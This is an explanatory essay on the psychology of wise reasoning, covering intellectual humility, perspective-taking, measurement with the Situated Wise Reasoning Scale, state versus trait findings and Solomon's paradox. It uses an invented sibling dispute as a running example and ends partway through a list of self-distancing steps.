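# Wise reasoning and its effects on interpersonal and political conflict

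## What psychologists mean by wise reasoning

Psychologists use "wise reasoning" to mean a way of thinking about social problems. Someone who reasons wisely about a quarrel admits the limits of what they know, considers how the other people involved see it, expects circumstances to change, and looks for a settlement that serves more than one side. The idea comes from the psychology of wisdom, a young field. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023), in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, found fewer than ten journal articles per decade with "wisdom" as a keyword before the 1980s, and 720 from 2010 onwards. Much of the work on wise reasoning comes from Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and various collaborators. They and others have studied whether people who reason this way stay calmer after an insult, get on better with their partners, cooperate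 more over money and feel less hostile to political opponents. Some of these researchers now propose wise reasoning as a model for artificial intelligence.

An ordinary family dispute can illustrate what psychologists mean by wise reasoning. Anna and Tom disagree about their mother, who is 82, lives alone and fell in her kitchen last month. Anna lives nearby, does most of the caring and wants her mother to move into a care home. Tom lives three hours away and wants their mother to stay in her own house.

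Anna first thinks that Tom has no idea what the work involves. He turns up at Christmas and, in her view, objects only because the fees would use up his inheritance. She tells herself that he has been selfish since he was ten and always will be. She plans to book the place herself and tell him afterwards.

Her second line of thought starts from the same facts. She recognizes that she is guessing about the inheritance and has not asked the doctor how likely another fall is (intellectual humility). Tom sees their mother on her good weekends, when she cooks and gossips, so a care home probably looks to him like a punishment (perspective-taking). Their mother's hip may heal by spring, or her memory may get worse, and either would change what she needs (recognition of change). Tom could pay for a carer to come every morning for three months, after which he and his sister would reconsider (the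 search for compromise or integration).

### The four components

*Intellectual humility* means recognising that one's knowledge is limited and that one may be wrong. It concerns the belief at hand rather than a person's manner, so Anna can be brusque on the telephone and still notice that she has no evidence about Tom's motives. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* (2026) reproduces a questionnaire item on whether people "carefully examine whether one's view of the situation may be wrong".

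*Perspective-taking* means trying to understand how a situation looks to another person involved in it. Only the attempt is required, so Anna would still get credit under most scoring schemes even if she misunderstood Tom.

*Recognition of change* means recognizing that circumstances will shift over time and that a conflict could unfold in more than one way. Anna denies both when she says "he always will be."

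The last component has two names because it covers two kinds of settlement. In a *compromise*, each side gives something up, as when the mother spends the winter in the home and the summer in her house. In *integration*, a solution meets the main interests of both sides. If Anna wants safety and some sleep, and Tom wants their mother to keep her own kitchen, the morning carer may give each of them nearly everything they want.

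Anna could go through the whole second line of thought and still conclude, with better reasons, that the mother has to move. Grossmann and Brienza (2018) say in *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* that a wise approach draws attention to the wider situation and the different interests in it without necessarily favouring a single solution.

Researchers group these four together because, in their view, each requires a person to step outside their own viewpoint. To doubt a belief, Anna has to see it as something she could give up. To expect change, she has to think beyond the present moment, in which she is tired and still thinking about the kitchen floor. Seeing Tom's side is by definition a step outside her own, and looking for a compromise means treating his interests as important in themselves. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining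 and building wise machines*, call the four together "perspectival metacognition". Metacognition is the monitoring and regulating of one's own thinking, and much of it has nothing to do with other people, such as checking a sum or noticing that one has forgotten a name. Perspectival metacognition is for problems that require coordinating several partly incompatible standpoints and have no established correct answer to check against.

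There is some evidence for this common root. *Wisdom and How to Cultivate It*, a review of experiments, diary studies and cross-cultural work, reports that all four features vary a great deal from one situation to the next and rise in settings that pull people away from an egocentric viewpoint. But a common root does not imply a single underlying quality, and the newest data count against one. In *Wisdom Reconsidered*, Smith, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) followed 499 North American adults for a year and repeatedly asked them how they had thought about bad experiences. A model that treated the four features as separate things that influence one another fitted the answers better than models with one hidden trait behind them all. An average score for "wise reasoning" may therefore hide differences between the features. When a later study finds that a higher average goes with less anger, one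 feature may account for the link.

The lists also differ a little between instruments. Coders who score written answers have used six headings, adding flexibility and conflict resolution. The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale (SWIS), a questionnaire about one remembered conflict, has five. The fifth is whether people looked at the event as an outside observer would. This is slightly awkward because many researchers regard the observer's view as a cause of wise reasoning, while the scale counts it as a part.

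### Where the idea came from, and its rivals

Paul Baltes and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin published the first formal definition and test of wisdom in 1990. Their Berlin wisdom model defines wisdom as expert knowledge about the difficult matters of human life, much as a chess master has expert knowledge of chess. People taking the test think aloud about a short problem, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away, and trained raters score what they say on five criteria. The first two are factual knowledge about how lives go and practical knowledge about how to handle them. The other three are awareness of context, acceptance that people hold different values, and a grasp of uncertainty. A flat "no, she is too young" would presumably score poorly on these last three, even if it is sensible advice. The components described above recognisably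 derive from the same three criteria.

Robert Sternberg's balance theory, from 1998, focuses on the solution rather than the thinking. Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, summarise a wise solution in this theory as one that aims at a common good and balances one's own interests with those of other people and the wider community, and the short term with the long term. It also balances three responses to a bad situation: adapting to it, changing it or leaving. Including leaving is useful because some conflicts are best walked away from, whereas Grossmann's group gives credit for seeking a resolution when it scores wise reasoning.

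The sociologist Monika Ardelt treats wisdom as a quality of the person. Her three-dimensional model combines a desire to know the truth about life (the cognitive dimension), a willingness to look at things from different sides and to examine oneself (the reflective dimension), and sympathetic, compassionate love for others. The first two overlap with the Berlin criteria, but the third is not among them. In Ardelt's view, someone who knows a great deal about life and reasons about it skillfully could still lack wisdom because they don't care about other people.

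Grossmann's research programme kept the Berlin tradition's focus on thinking but dropped most of its focus on stored knowledge. Its first large study, *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age* (2010), gave a representative community sample stories about conflicts between groups and between individuals, and asked them to predict what would happen next. Older people considered multiple perspectives, compromise and the limits of knowledge more than younger people did, even though fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar abstract problems) declines with age. Professional counsellors and wisdom researchers validated the scheme used to code the responses. The age finding is less secure than the method. According to Glück and Weststrate, studies with other measures have found that wisdom rises with age, falls, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or shows none of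 these patterns.

By then, nearly every research team had its own definition. In 2019 a task force of wisdom researchers tried to settle on one, and Grossmann and colleagues published the result in 2020 as the *common wisdom model*. Its first part is perspectival metacognition, roughly the four components plus reflection and attention to context. Its second part is a set of moral aspirations, which the 2010 work did not score. Dong and colleagues describe these as a wish to balance one's own interests with those of others, to pursue the truth, and to acknowledge the humanity one's own group shares with outsiders.

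The moral part of wise reasoning matters because the thinking skills alone can serve selfish aims. Suppose Tom does want the inheritance. He could take Anna's perspective very accurately to learn which words will wear her down, and he could privately admit that he might be wrong about the doctor without telling her. Requiring a search for compromise rules out some of this behavior, but a clever manipulator can offer compromises too. Johnson and colleagues suggest that good thinking and good aims may be more closely linked than they seem, because people who deal with the same partners repeatedly, or whose reputation is at stake, often do best for themselves by serving the common good. That is plausible for siblings, but much less so for strangers or for political opponents who never meet.

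### What a reasoning-only account leaves out

The sharpest criticism of the common model came from Judith Glück, a psychologist at the University of Klagenfurt. In *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life* (2020), Glück admits to yelling and slamming doors in family conflicts, despite being able to answer a difficult life problem in a way that raters would probably score as wise. The problem in those conflicts is handling emotion. Glück therefore proposed calling the common model a model of wise *reasoning* and keeping the word wisdom for something that includes empathy and emotional regulation. Most experts seem to want both included. In a 2010 survey by Jeste and colleagues, 30 wisdom experts rated the importance of 47 characteristics from 1 to 9. Recognising the limits of one's knowledge scored highest at 8.8, but empathy got 8.3 and emotional regulation 8.0.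 Glück thinks the emotional parts were left out of the 2020 model because it kept only what nearly everyone could agree on.

Lees and Young (2020) argued in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind* that the model also needs an account of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. This matters to the earlier point about credit for the mere attempt, since someone who earnestly tries to understand his brother but misreads him could make a quarrel worse. Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues object that many psychologists try to explain wise thinking without the feelings, context and unity of character involved in *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom.

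Grossmann and Brienza already concede much of this. They call their definition narrow and warn that their findings do not apply to wisdom as a whole. That seems the right way to read the research, and it makes the objection about emotion more pressing in research on conflict. An account of reasoning can be sound for someone quietly reading about a stranger's quarrel, but studies that use imaginary conflicts cannot show whether the same person could still reason that way while someone shouts at them over the phone late at night.

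### Neighbours that are easy to confuse with it

Anna might be clever without being wise. She draws up a spreadsheet of the falls, the fees and every visit Tom has missed, and all her figures are correct. Grossmann and Brienza discuss a similar case, in which a woman complains to an American advice columnist that her husband shows political news clips to visiting friends and will not stop. A wise response might begin by considering how little she knows about his motives and what the friends want. An intelligent but self-focused response could be to collect the best evidence against him, which would probably lead him to collect evidence against her. Intelligence helps most with well-structured problems, where all the relevant quantities are known. Family quarrels are ill-structured because the goals conflict, information is missing, and nobody can say in advance what would count as a solution.

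Glück and Weststrate think a person probably needs a certain amount of intelligence to act wisely, but that more makes little difference after that. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Factors That Foster Wise Reasoning*, which summarises Grossmann's work, reports that wise reasoning has only small positive relationships with crystallized intelligence (accumulated knowledge and vocabulary) and with the personality traits of openness and agreeableness.

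Empathy alone looks quite different from the spreadsheet. Tom cries on the telephone, and Anna feels his guilt so keenly that she promises their mother can stay at home. She hasn't thought about the stairs or icy weather, or asked what their mother wants. Glück makes a similar point about people giving support, who have to feel with the other person but not so much that they lose sight of the wider situation.

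In another version of the same evening, Anna gives in because she is agreeable, meaning warm, trusting and reluctant to fight. She and Tom are at peace by Sunday, but she never learned what he was afraid of, and the plan collapses in its first week. This is one reason why the absence of open conflict is a poor test of wisdom.

Doubt alone can also sound like intellectual humility. The remark "Who can really know what's best for her?" is true, but someone who says it and then doesn't call the doctor, take an interest in Tom's view or propose anything is just putting things off.

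Finally, their aunt left school at fifteen, finds tears tiresome and argues with everybody. But she says that she may have misjudged Tom, asks what her sister will need a year from now, and proposes the three-month trial. She is reasoning wisely, though she shows little cleverness, warmth or politeness, and only as much doubt as is useful.

### How to read the numbers

Studies in this field report their results in a few standard statistics.

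A *correlation*, written *r*, describes how closely two measurements go together across people. It runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect match). By a rough convention, .10 is small, .30 medium and .50 large. Squaring *r* gives the share of variation the two measures have in common. Glück and Weststrate give figures from a study of people who had described hard times in their own lives. Their scores on Ardelt's questionnaire and the Berlin test correlated at only .25, a shared variation of about 6 per cent. The correlation was .72, or about 52 per cent shared variation, when raters applied the criteria of both theories to the same interview transcripts. Glück and Weststrate conclude that the theories agree better than the instruments do. A finding from one wisdom test may therefore well not appear with another.

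Experiments usually compare group averages. The *standardised difference*, *d*, is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

If *d* is 0.5 and the scores follow a bell curve, about 69 per cent of the higher group score above the lower group's average. If *d* is 0.2, the figure is 58 per cent, not far from the 50 per cent expected if the groups did not differ. *Hedges' g* is *d* with a small correction, because *d* comes out slightly too large in small samples. The correction lowers *d* by about 4 per cent with ten people in each group and hardly matters with a hundred in each.

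*Partial eta squared* (ηp²) appears when an experiment varies several things at once. It is the variation that one factor accounts for, divided by that variation plus the unexplained remainder:

ηp² = effect variation / (effect variation + error variation)

Partial eta squared (ηp²) looks small beside *d* for the same effect. For two equal groups in a simple experiment, a ηp² of .06 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.5 and an *r* of about .24. Because the formula for ηp² leaves out the variance explained by other factors, values from experiments with different designs are not directly comparable.

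An *interaction* means that the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, an exercise might lower anger by two points among people who began furious and not at all among people who were only annoyed. With equal numbers of each, the average effect is one point, which describes neither group. Glück and Weststrate propose an interaction when they argue that knowledge and metacognition lead to wise behaviour in hard situations only if a person is also calm, curious and concerned for others. To show an interaction, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects directly. Finding a clear effect in one group and an unclear one in the other is not enough, though researchers sometimes present it as if it were.

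The most important caution is that wise reasoning may not cause the benefits associated with it. *A route to well-being* (2013) found, in a random sample of Americans, that people who reasoned more wisely about social conflicts also had better relationships and less negative emotion. But good relationships and good moods could instead make people reason more wisely. It is easy to be fair to a brother who has always been decent, and people do reason more wisely when they are in a good mood. A third factor, such as social class, could also influence both. Brienza and Grossmann (2017), in *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts across regions*, surveyed 2,145 people online and tested 299 more in person, and found that those of higher class reasoned less wisely about conflicts with other people, even after allowing for cognitive ability. Class also affects many other parts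 of people's lives, including what they have to quarrel about.

A systematic review, *Wisdom in time*, found that many conclusions about the effects of wisdom rest on cross-sectional data, meaning measurements taken at a single moment. Following people over time helps because it shows which change came first, but it does not rule out a third factor that caused both. Randomly assigning people to do an exercise or not does rule this out, because the two groups should differ only by chance before the exercise begins. Even then, the experiment shows the effect of the exercise, which is not necessarily the effect of wiser reasoning. For example, an instruction to think about a quarrel as an observer would may calm people directly, and they may reason more wisely because they are calmer.

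## How wise reasoning is measured, and whether it is a state or a trait

Researchers measure wise reasoning in three main ways. Trained raters score what people say about a conflict in a story, people describe themselves in general terms, or people recall one recent conflict of their own and report how they thought at the time. Scores from the three methods agree only modestly, and whether older people appear wiser depends on the method.

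### Scoring what people say about a story

In the procedure Brienza and Grossmann describe, an interviewer hands the participant a real letter to the newspaper columnist "Dear Abby", 145 to 180 words long, about trouble between siblings, friends or spouses. The participant talks about how the story developed, why it went that way, how the conflict ended and what the people in it should do. The researchers transcribe the answer and remove details of the speaker's background. Two trained raters, who do not know the hypothesis or the speaker's age, gender or social class, then score each feature of wise reasoning from 1 (not at all) to 3 (a lot). For conflicts between groups, the interviewers use made-up newspaper articles about an unfamiliar country where two equally strong groups are at odds over immigration, natural resources or political power.

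Suppose Anna, who was quarrelling with her brother Tom about their mother's care, reads a letter from a woman whose sister has stopped speaking to her over a loan. Anna says, "They'll probably make up by Christmas, unless the sister needs the money more than she lets on. We can't tell from this. I'd find out before I did anything." A rater might give her 3 for admitting the limits of her knowledge, 2 for recognizing that the situation could change, 2 for considering the sister's viewpoint, and 1 for compromise, because she proposes none. Her average would be 2.

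The main advantage of this method is that people have to produce the reasoning and cannot just claim it. But it is slow and expensive, raters need a different codebook for each kind of story, and researchers cannot hold such an interview in the middle of a real quarrel. The method also favors talkative people. In interviews with 199 adults in Michigan, Brienza and Grossmann found that each extra hundred words was associated with a score about 0.2 standard deviations higher, even after they controlled for education and cognitive ability. *Gender Effect on Views of Wisdom and Wisdom Levels* also criticizes performance tests for rewarding clever problem-solving while ignoring whether the solution is morally good.

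*Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age*, a 2010 study, used this method and found that older people scored higher. Richard Nisbett, its senior author, told HealthDay (2010) that there was now some evidence for the old belief that older people are wiser. The paper suggested giving older people key roles in legal decisions, counselling and negotiations between groups.

That was a large inference to draw from answers about strangers' conflicts, and later results have weakened it. *Aging and Wisdom* (2012) reports interviews with random samples in the American Midwest and around Tokyo, in which scores rose with age among the Americans but not among the Japanese. Younger Japanese people outscored Americans of the same age on conflicts between groups, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Does Wisdom Really Come with Age?*. Older Americans' advantage over younger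 ones also seems to depend on the conflict being somebody else's. Grossmann and Kross's *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (2014) found that people reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. It found no age difference for personal conflicts, according to *Aging and wisdom*, a review of decision making in later life. When North Americans filled in the SWIS about their own quarrels, scores fell with age until about 45 and rose after that.

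### Asking people what they are like

A much easier method is to have people rate their own wisdom. The best-known questionnaires break this into many smaller claims. On the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale, people rate their agreement with 40 statements, such as "I have overcome many painful events in my life". Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale has 39, including "I always try to look at all sides of a problem". On the Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory, people compare themselves with how they were five years ago, for example in whether they are now more inclined to quiet contemplation.

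Anna could strongly agree with the statement about looking at all sides, then decide an hour later that Tom has been selfish since he was ten. Her answer would be honest, but it summarises decades of her life, and most people judge themselves favourably in such summaries. Self-reports of intellectual humility are even less reliable, because a humble person may hesitate to claim it while an arrogant one chooses the highest rating. Glück and Weststrate think that humility and self-reflection may bias any kind of self-report, which would include the SWIS.

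In *How to measure wisdom*, Glück, König and colleagues (2013) compared five measures and found none entirely convincing. They suspected that the problem was a lack of emotional involvement, since questionnaires and stories about strangers stir little emotion. They thought people's accounts of their own difficult experiences might work better.

### Reconstructing one conflict

Brienza, Kung and colleagues (2018), in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, designed the SWIS to keep the convenience of a questionnaire while tying the answers to a real event. Respondents pick a single disagreement from the past few months, usually with a friend or workmate, that isn't part of a recurring quarrel. They first answer questions about where they were, what was going on, and what they thought and felt. Such concrete details help people remember an episode instead of relying on their general idea of themselves.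 They then rate 21 statements about what they did during the disagreement, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much).

Here are Anna's invented answers about the evening when she and Tom argued over the care home:

| Component | Sample item | Anna's answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' perspectives | "Put myself in the other person's shoes" | 4, 2, 4, 2 | 3.0 |
| Change and multiple outcomes | "Looked for different solutions as the situation evolved" | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.5 |
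| Intellectual humility | "Double-checked whether my opinion on the situation might be incorrect" | 2, 2, 1, 3 | 2.0 |
| Compromise and resolution | "Considered first whether a compromise was possible in resolving the situation" | 4, 3, 4, 5, 4 | 4.0 |
| Outsider's viewpoint | "Wondered what I would think if I was somebody else watching the situation" | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 |

Anna's overall score is the average of her five component averages, (3.0 + 3.5 + 2.0 + 4.0 + 1.5) / 5 = 2.8. Averaging within each component first keeps the component with five items from counting more than the others. In a sample of 300 people, about half of them from Britain and Ireland, the mean was 2.94 with a standard deviation of 0.75, so Anna's score is about a fifth of a standard deviation below the mean.

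People who reason in very different ways can get the same overall score. Anna, who scored 2.8, badly wanted to settle the matter and hardly doubted herself. Somebody who doubted everything and did not care about settling could also score 2.8.

### How well the scale holds up

Brienza and colleagues tested the scale on 4,463 people in ten samples. Nearly three quarters came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and most of the rest were students at Waterloo.

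People who score high on one item tend to score high on the others. Psychologists usually measure this consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which runs from 0 to 1. It was between .91 and .94 in the sample of 300, and .90 for a Chinese version used in *Southerners Are Wiser Than Northerners Regarding Interpersonal Conflicts in China*. Some of this consistency may come from a tendency to agree with statements regardless of what they say. The researchers dropped the nine negatively worded items from their original 46 because answers to them clustered by wording rather than content. Agreement raises the score on all 21 items in the final scale, so a person who agrees with everything gets a perfect score.

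The tests for self-flattery are more impressive. Some participants completed a questionnaire designed to detect two kinds of self-flattery. People who agree with claims like "I never regret my decisions" score higher on self-deception, and those who agree with claims like "I never cover up my mistakes" score higher on impression management. Participants also rated how prone they and the average American were to a self-serving bias. The gap between the two ratings measures the "bias blind spot", the belief that one is less biased than other people. They also read four short stories about someone who behaved well or badly under unusual circumstances, and were counted as biased if they attributed the behaviour to character alone or to circumstances alone.

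| Correlation with | SWIS | General self-descriptions (three scales) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-deception | −.05 | .17 to .36 |
| Impression management | .07 | .22 to .40 |
| Bias blind spot | −.01 | .18 to .25 |
| One-sided explanations of behaviour | −.11 | −.13 to −.02 |

People who describe themselves as wise in general therefore tend to flatter themselves, while high scorers on the SWIS do not. To test whether the difference came from the items or the method, Brienza and colleagues rewrote 13 of the SWIS statements as general claims and gave them to 501 students. The correlation with impression management rose to .30. The comparison is imperfect because these were different people who took a shorter test of self-flattery, but it suggests that recalling a specific event matters.

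Agreement with outside raters was weaker. In March 2014, just after the referendum in Crimea, 240 people read a summary of the conflict in Ukraine and wrote what they thought would happen, why, and what should be done. They then filled in a version of the SWIS about their thinking while they wrote, and two raters scored the written answers. The coefficient between the self-ratings and the raters' scores was .19, or between 3 and 4 per cent of shared variation. Brienza and colleagues point out that self-ratings and observers' ratings agree about this well for other psychological characteristics. But agreement differed between components, which raises a concern about the scale. People's reports of seeking compromise predicted the raters' scores (.29), but their reports of intellectual humility did not reliably do so (.11).

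Most theories hold that a wise person balances their own interests against other people's, so the researchers also looked for signs of this balance in two hypothetical games with no money at stake. In one, participants imagined fishing in shared waters and chose between trawling, which paid the individual more, and a sustainable catch, which was better for everyone if everyone chose it. In the other, they could take up to 400 chips from a common pot, and the experimenters would double and share out whatever was left. SWIS scores correlated at .17 with choosing the sustainable catch and at .12 with taking fewer chips, though the second correlation just missed statistical significance. Higher scorers also more often reported trying to solve their own conflicts together with the other person (.24) and less often reported retaliating (−.13).

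Another measure compared two kinds of goal in the conflict people had recalled: influencing the other person and adjusting to them. Participants rated both from 0 to 5, and the researchers computed

balance = (influence + adjustment) / 2 − |influence − adjustment|

If Anna rates influence 4 and adjustment 2, her balance is the average of the two ratings minus the difference between them, or 3 − 2 = 1. If she had rated both 3, it would be 3 − 0 = 3. SWIS scores explained 12 per cent of the variation in balance beyond what the three general scales explained, and two of those scales were associated with less balance.

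The term "balance" slightly overstates what the measure captured. Most participants cared far more about influence (4.1 on average) than about adjustment (2.3), so they could improve their scores by giving in more. Further analyses confirmed that wiser reasoners had stronger adjustment goals, measured with items such as "Go along with what the other person wants", and took more of the blame. That may well be an improvement for someone domineering, but it is not obviously one for someone who already gives way too easily. The fishing game has the same limitation, since it credits cooperation and has no option that protects both sides equally.

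### Did people think it, or wish they had?

The most serious doubt about the SWIS is that people may report what they wish they had thought. By the time Anna fills in the questionnaire, she and Tom may have made up, and she may sincerely remember considering his side on the evening itself when she first did so two days later. The tests for self-flattery do not address this problem. They rule out that high scorers are merely people who boast on every questionnaire, but honest and modest people can also misremember.

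A little evidence suggests that people distinguish how they think they should reason from how they remember reasoning. *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox* used a version of the SWIS with changed instructions, in which people rated how useful each strategy would be, and the average was 3.61. When people in the British and North American sample reported what they had actually done, the averages for two conflicts were 2.94 and 3.01. These figures would probably be closer to 3.61 if people simply reported their ideals. However, the samples and the labels on the rating scale differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

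Comparing the respondent's account with that of someone else who was there would settle the matter. The Crimea test does not provide this comparison, because people had just finished writing and had no quarrel of their own to remember. Brienza and colleagues suggest asking people who know the respondent to judge the same episode. Tom would be partial, but he would at least know whether Anna had asked for his opinion.

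### State and trait

A *trait* is how someone tends to think across occasions, and a *state* is how they think on one occasion. Anna's score of 2.8 reflects how she usually reasons if wise reasoning is mainly a trait, or how she reasoned that evening if it is mainly a state. Many personality psychologists now combine the two by treating a trait as the whole spread of a person's states, with the average as its most useful summary.

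Researchers can work out how much each matters by measuring the same people several times. The share of variance that lies between persons is

share = between / (between + within)

where "between" is the variance of different people's long-run averages and "within" is the variance of each person's scores around their own average. Suppose these are 0.2 and 0.3. The share is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. Forty per cent of the variation in single scores then reflects who is answering, and sixty per cent reflects the occasion, including plain measurement error.

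A share of 0.4 does not mean that the trait is unreal or out of reach. Ups and downs on separate occasions partly cancel when researchers average them, so that with *k* occasions the within-person part shrinks to within / *k*:

reliability of the average = between / (between + within / *k*)

With one occasion the result is .40, with three it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1) = .67, and with nine it is .86. Suppose Tom's long-run average is 3.4, Anna's is 3.0, and their scores follow a bell curve. Anna would still outscore Tom about 30 per cent of the time if each described one conflict, but her average would be higher than his only about 6 per cent of the time if each described nine.

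But averaging does not remove errors that repeat. If Anna rates herself a little too favorably every time, her average over nine conflicts will be very reliable but still too favorable.

Brienza and colleagues estimated the stability of wise reasoning in two samples. When 290 people took the SWIS again at least two years later, their two scores correlated at .48. When the 300 people in the other sample described two conflicts in one sitting, the correlation was .29. The correlation over two years was probably higher because the first group could choose any conflict they liked, and many may have chosen the same sort twice, while the second group had to choose different sorts, such as one with a friend and one with a relative. Some of the stability that looks like a trait therefore probably comes from people's circumstances staying the same.

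Among the components, taking an outsider's viewpoint was fairly consistent across the two dissimilar conflicts (.45), but searching for compromise was hardly consistent (.16). Whether people look for a compromise seems to depend heavily on whom they are arguing with and what about.

The correlation between scores on two occasions roughly estimates the share of variance that comes from differences between people, so researchers can also use it to work out how many measurements they need. Brienza and colleagues recommend three, covering at least two types of conflict, as a practical compromise. With a correlation of .29, three measurements give a reliability of only about .55, and reaching the conventional .70 would take six.

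### Nine days of small troubles

Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen (2016), in *Wise Reasoning in the Face of Everyday Life Challenges*, studied 152 men and women in Germany, with an average age of 27. Every day for nine days, participants received an email asking them to recall something bad from the day before, most often an argument, and to describe how they had responded. The researchers looked for intellectual humility, self-transcendence (seeing an event from beyond one's own position) and attention to other people's views and to compromise. These details come from Jarrett (2016), *Wisdom is more of a state than a trait*.

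People's scores varied more from day to day than their averages varied from person to person. Jarrett reports that the researchers thought at least nine occasions were needed to establish someone's general level. Participants reasoned more wisely about social situations than nonsocial ones, and more wisely when other people were present than when they were alone.

Grossmann and colleagues separated two kinds of link in the study. A state-level link compares a person with themselves, such as whether Anna is more forgiving on days when she reasons more wisely than she usually does. A trait-level link compares people, such as whether those who reason more wisely on average are also more forgiving on average. At the state level, when people reasoned more wisely than usual, they also tended to see the bigger picture, feel more positive emotion, have weaker emotional reactions and push thoughts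 away less. They were also more forgiving and used more *reappraisal*, which means changing how one feels about an event by thinking about it differently. At the trait level, the only links that remained were with reappraisal and emotional complexity (a more mixed set of feelings), not with forgiveness.

State-level links are stronger evidence than ordinary correlations in one respect, because they compare each person with themselves, so lasting differences in personality, upbringing or income cannot produce them. The nature of the event can still produce them, however. A colleague who apologises straight away is easier to understand and forgive, so understanding and forgiveness may rise on the same day without either causing the other.

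A wise disposition may still do people good. The trait-level analysis had only 152 people, most of them presumably young, compared with up to 1,368 diary entries for the state-level analysis, so it could easily have missed a modest link. Brienza and colleagues did find trait-level links in their sample of 300. A person's average score over two conflicts predicted a better balance between influence and adjustment, as did their departure from that average in each conflict.

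### Class, status and the kind of conflict

People reason slightly more wisely about some kinds of conflict than others. In the SWIS data, they reasoned more wisely about conflicts with friends than about conflicts at work, and more wisely about conflicts they thought were serious. The link with seriousness held mainly at the state level, meaning that the same person reasoned more wisely about whichever of two conflicts they thought was more serious.

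Brienza and Grossmann studied how wise reasoning relates to social class and to a person's status relative to their opponent. American states with higher average class had lower average SWIS scores (r = −.39). Correlations between state averages are often much larger than those between individuals, and here the individual correlation was small, at about −.11 by a rough conversion from the published statistics, or 1 per cent of the variation. People who had higher status than their opponent also reported less wise reasoning, partly because they felt less close to that person. Each participant described only one conflict, so this finding compares different people and does not show that a person's reasoning changes with their status.

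The Michigan interviews gave a similar result with a different method, which is reassuring. (Brienza and Grossmann's abstract gives the sample size as 299, but their methods section and statistics fit 199.) Adults who had never been to college scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher than the rest on the "Dear Abby" letters, although they did worse on standard tests of cognitive ability. The range of uncertainty for that difference ran from almost nothing to 0.8. Scores dropped between people with no college and people with some, but did not decline steadily with more education. For conflicts between groups, education made no significant difference.

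Brienza and Grossmann explain the pattern by arguing that people with little money depend more on relatives and neighbours and face more uncertainty, so they get more practice at managing relationships. This is plausible, and it would explain why the difference appears in personal conflicts but not political ones. But the evidence is mixed. Education had no significant effect in the SWIS validation, which supplied most of the online participants. The online result combined education with income, so income presumably accounted for much of it, whereas in Michigan education was the only measure of class.

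In *The Differential Performance of Wise Reasoning Among High School Students*, Lin, Wang and Wang (2025) varied the type of conflict in a randomised study of 1,015 Chinese adolescents. They found that conflicts with teachers prompted wiser reasoning than conflicts with other pupils. Coping style, meaning whether students concentrated on solving the problem or on managing their feelings, explained part of the difference. Looking for a compromise and taking an outsider's view were the parts of wise reasoning most closely tied to coping.

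This fits the finding on status, since students have less status than teachers, but not the idea that closeness explains the effect, since most teenagers are surely closer to their classmates. A simpler explanation is that students cannot easily win against a teacher, so they have good reason to look for a compromise. If so, some of what the SWIS measures as wisdom is caution towards people with more power. Because the students rated themselves, they may also have felt more obliged to say that they had considered the teacher's side.

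### What each view can explain

The trait view explains why people's scores still correlated after two years, and why those who reported reasoning wisely about a friend tended to report the same about Crimea (r = .44). The habit of agreeing with questionnaire items may account for some of both correlations. The trait view explains Glück's slammed doors much less well.

The state view accounts for those easily, but it explains very little until it specifies which features of a situation matter. The features identified so far include seriousness, status, company and the type of relationship, but none has shown a large effect. A pure state view also cannot explain why people differ in their average level of wise reasoning, or why some people repeatedly end up in the kind of quarrel in which they reason least wisely.

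The two views also have different practical consequences. A single SWIS score would be a poor way for a court to choose wise mediators, and so would age. For training, the size of the within-person variation is encouraging because it shows that most people already reason wisely some of the time. But a researcher who raises scores for ten minutes has changed a state, and has to keep measuring for weeks to learn whether people's averages have changed. The German diarists' scores rose gradually over the nine days, which may mean that daily reflection helped them, or only that they had worked out what the questions were meant to measure.

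## Why people reason more wisely about other people's problems

People seem to reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own, a tendency psychologists call *Solomon's paradox*. In the Bible, people travelled a long way for King Solomon's advice, but his poor judgment in his own life helped to ruin his kingdom.

Grossmann and Kross tested the idea in 2014 in three experiments with 693 people. The first involved 104 University of Michigan students who were in relationships. About half, chosen at random, imagined that their partner had admitted to having sex with a close friend of theirs. The others imagined the same thing happening to their best friend. The students spent a few minutes thinking about how the relationship would develop. Then they rated how important it was to get more information and to search for a compromise, and how far they had considered the other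 people's perspectives. They also listed ways things could turn out, usually about three. Judges counted these without knowing which version the student had heard.

The researchers combined these four measures into one score with an average of zero. Students thinking about a friend averaged 0.49, and those thinking about themselves averaged −0.51. This difference is very large for psychology (partial eta squared = .25, equivalent to a *d* of about 1.1). Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since a betrayed partner can have good reasons not to want a compromise.

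### How to step back from a quarrel

*Self-distancing* means thinking about one's own experience as an observer would, and *self-immersion* means thinking about it from inside, in the first person. If people reason better about a friend's trouble because they are further from it, then stepping back from their own trouble should help too. The instructions in these experiments and in later diary studies amount to a procedure that anyone can follow:

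1. Pick one recent event. Recall when and where it happened, who was there and what each person did.
2. Picture the event from outside, with yourself as one of the people in it.
3. Ask why that person feels and acts as they do, using your own name. After her argument with Tom, Anna would ask "Why is Anna so angry?" instead of "Why am I so angry?"
4. Think or write about the event for at least a minute, using your name and "he", "she" or "they" wherever you would normally use "I".

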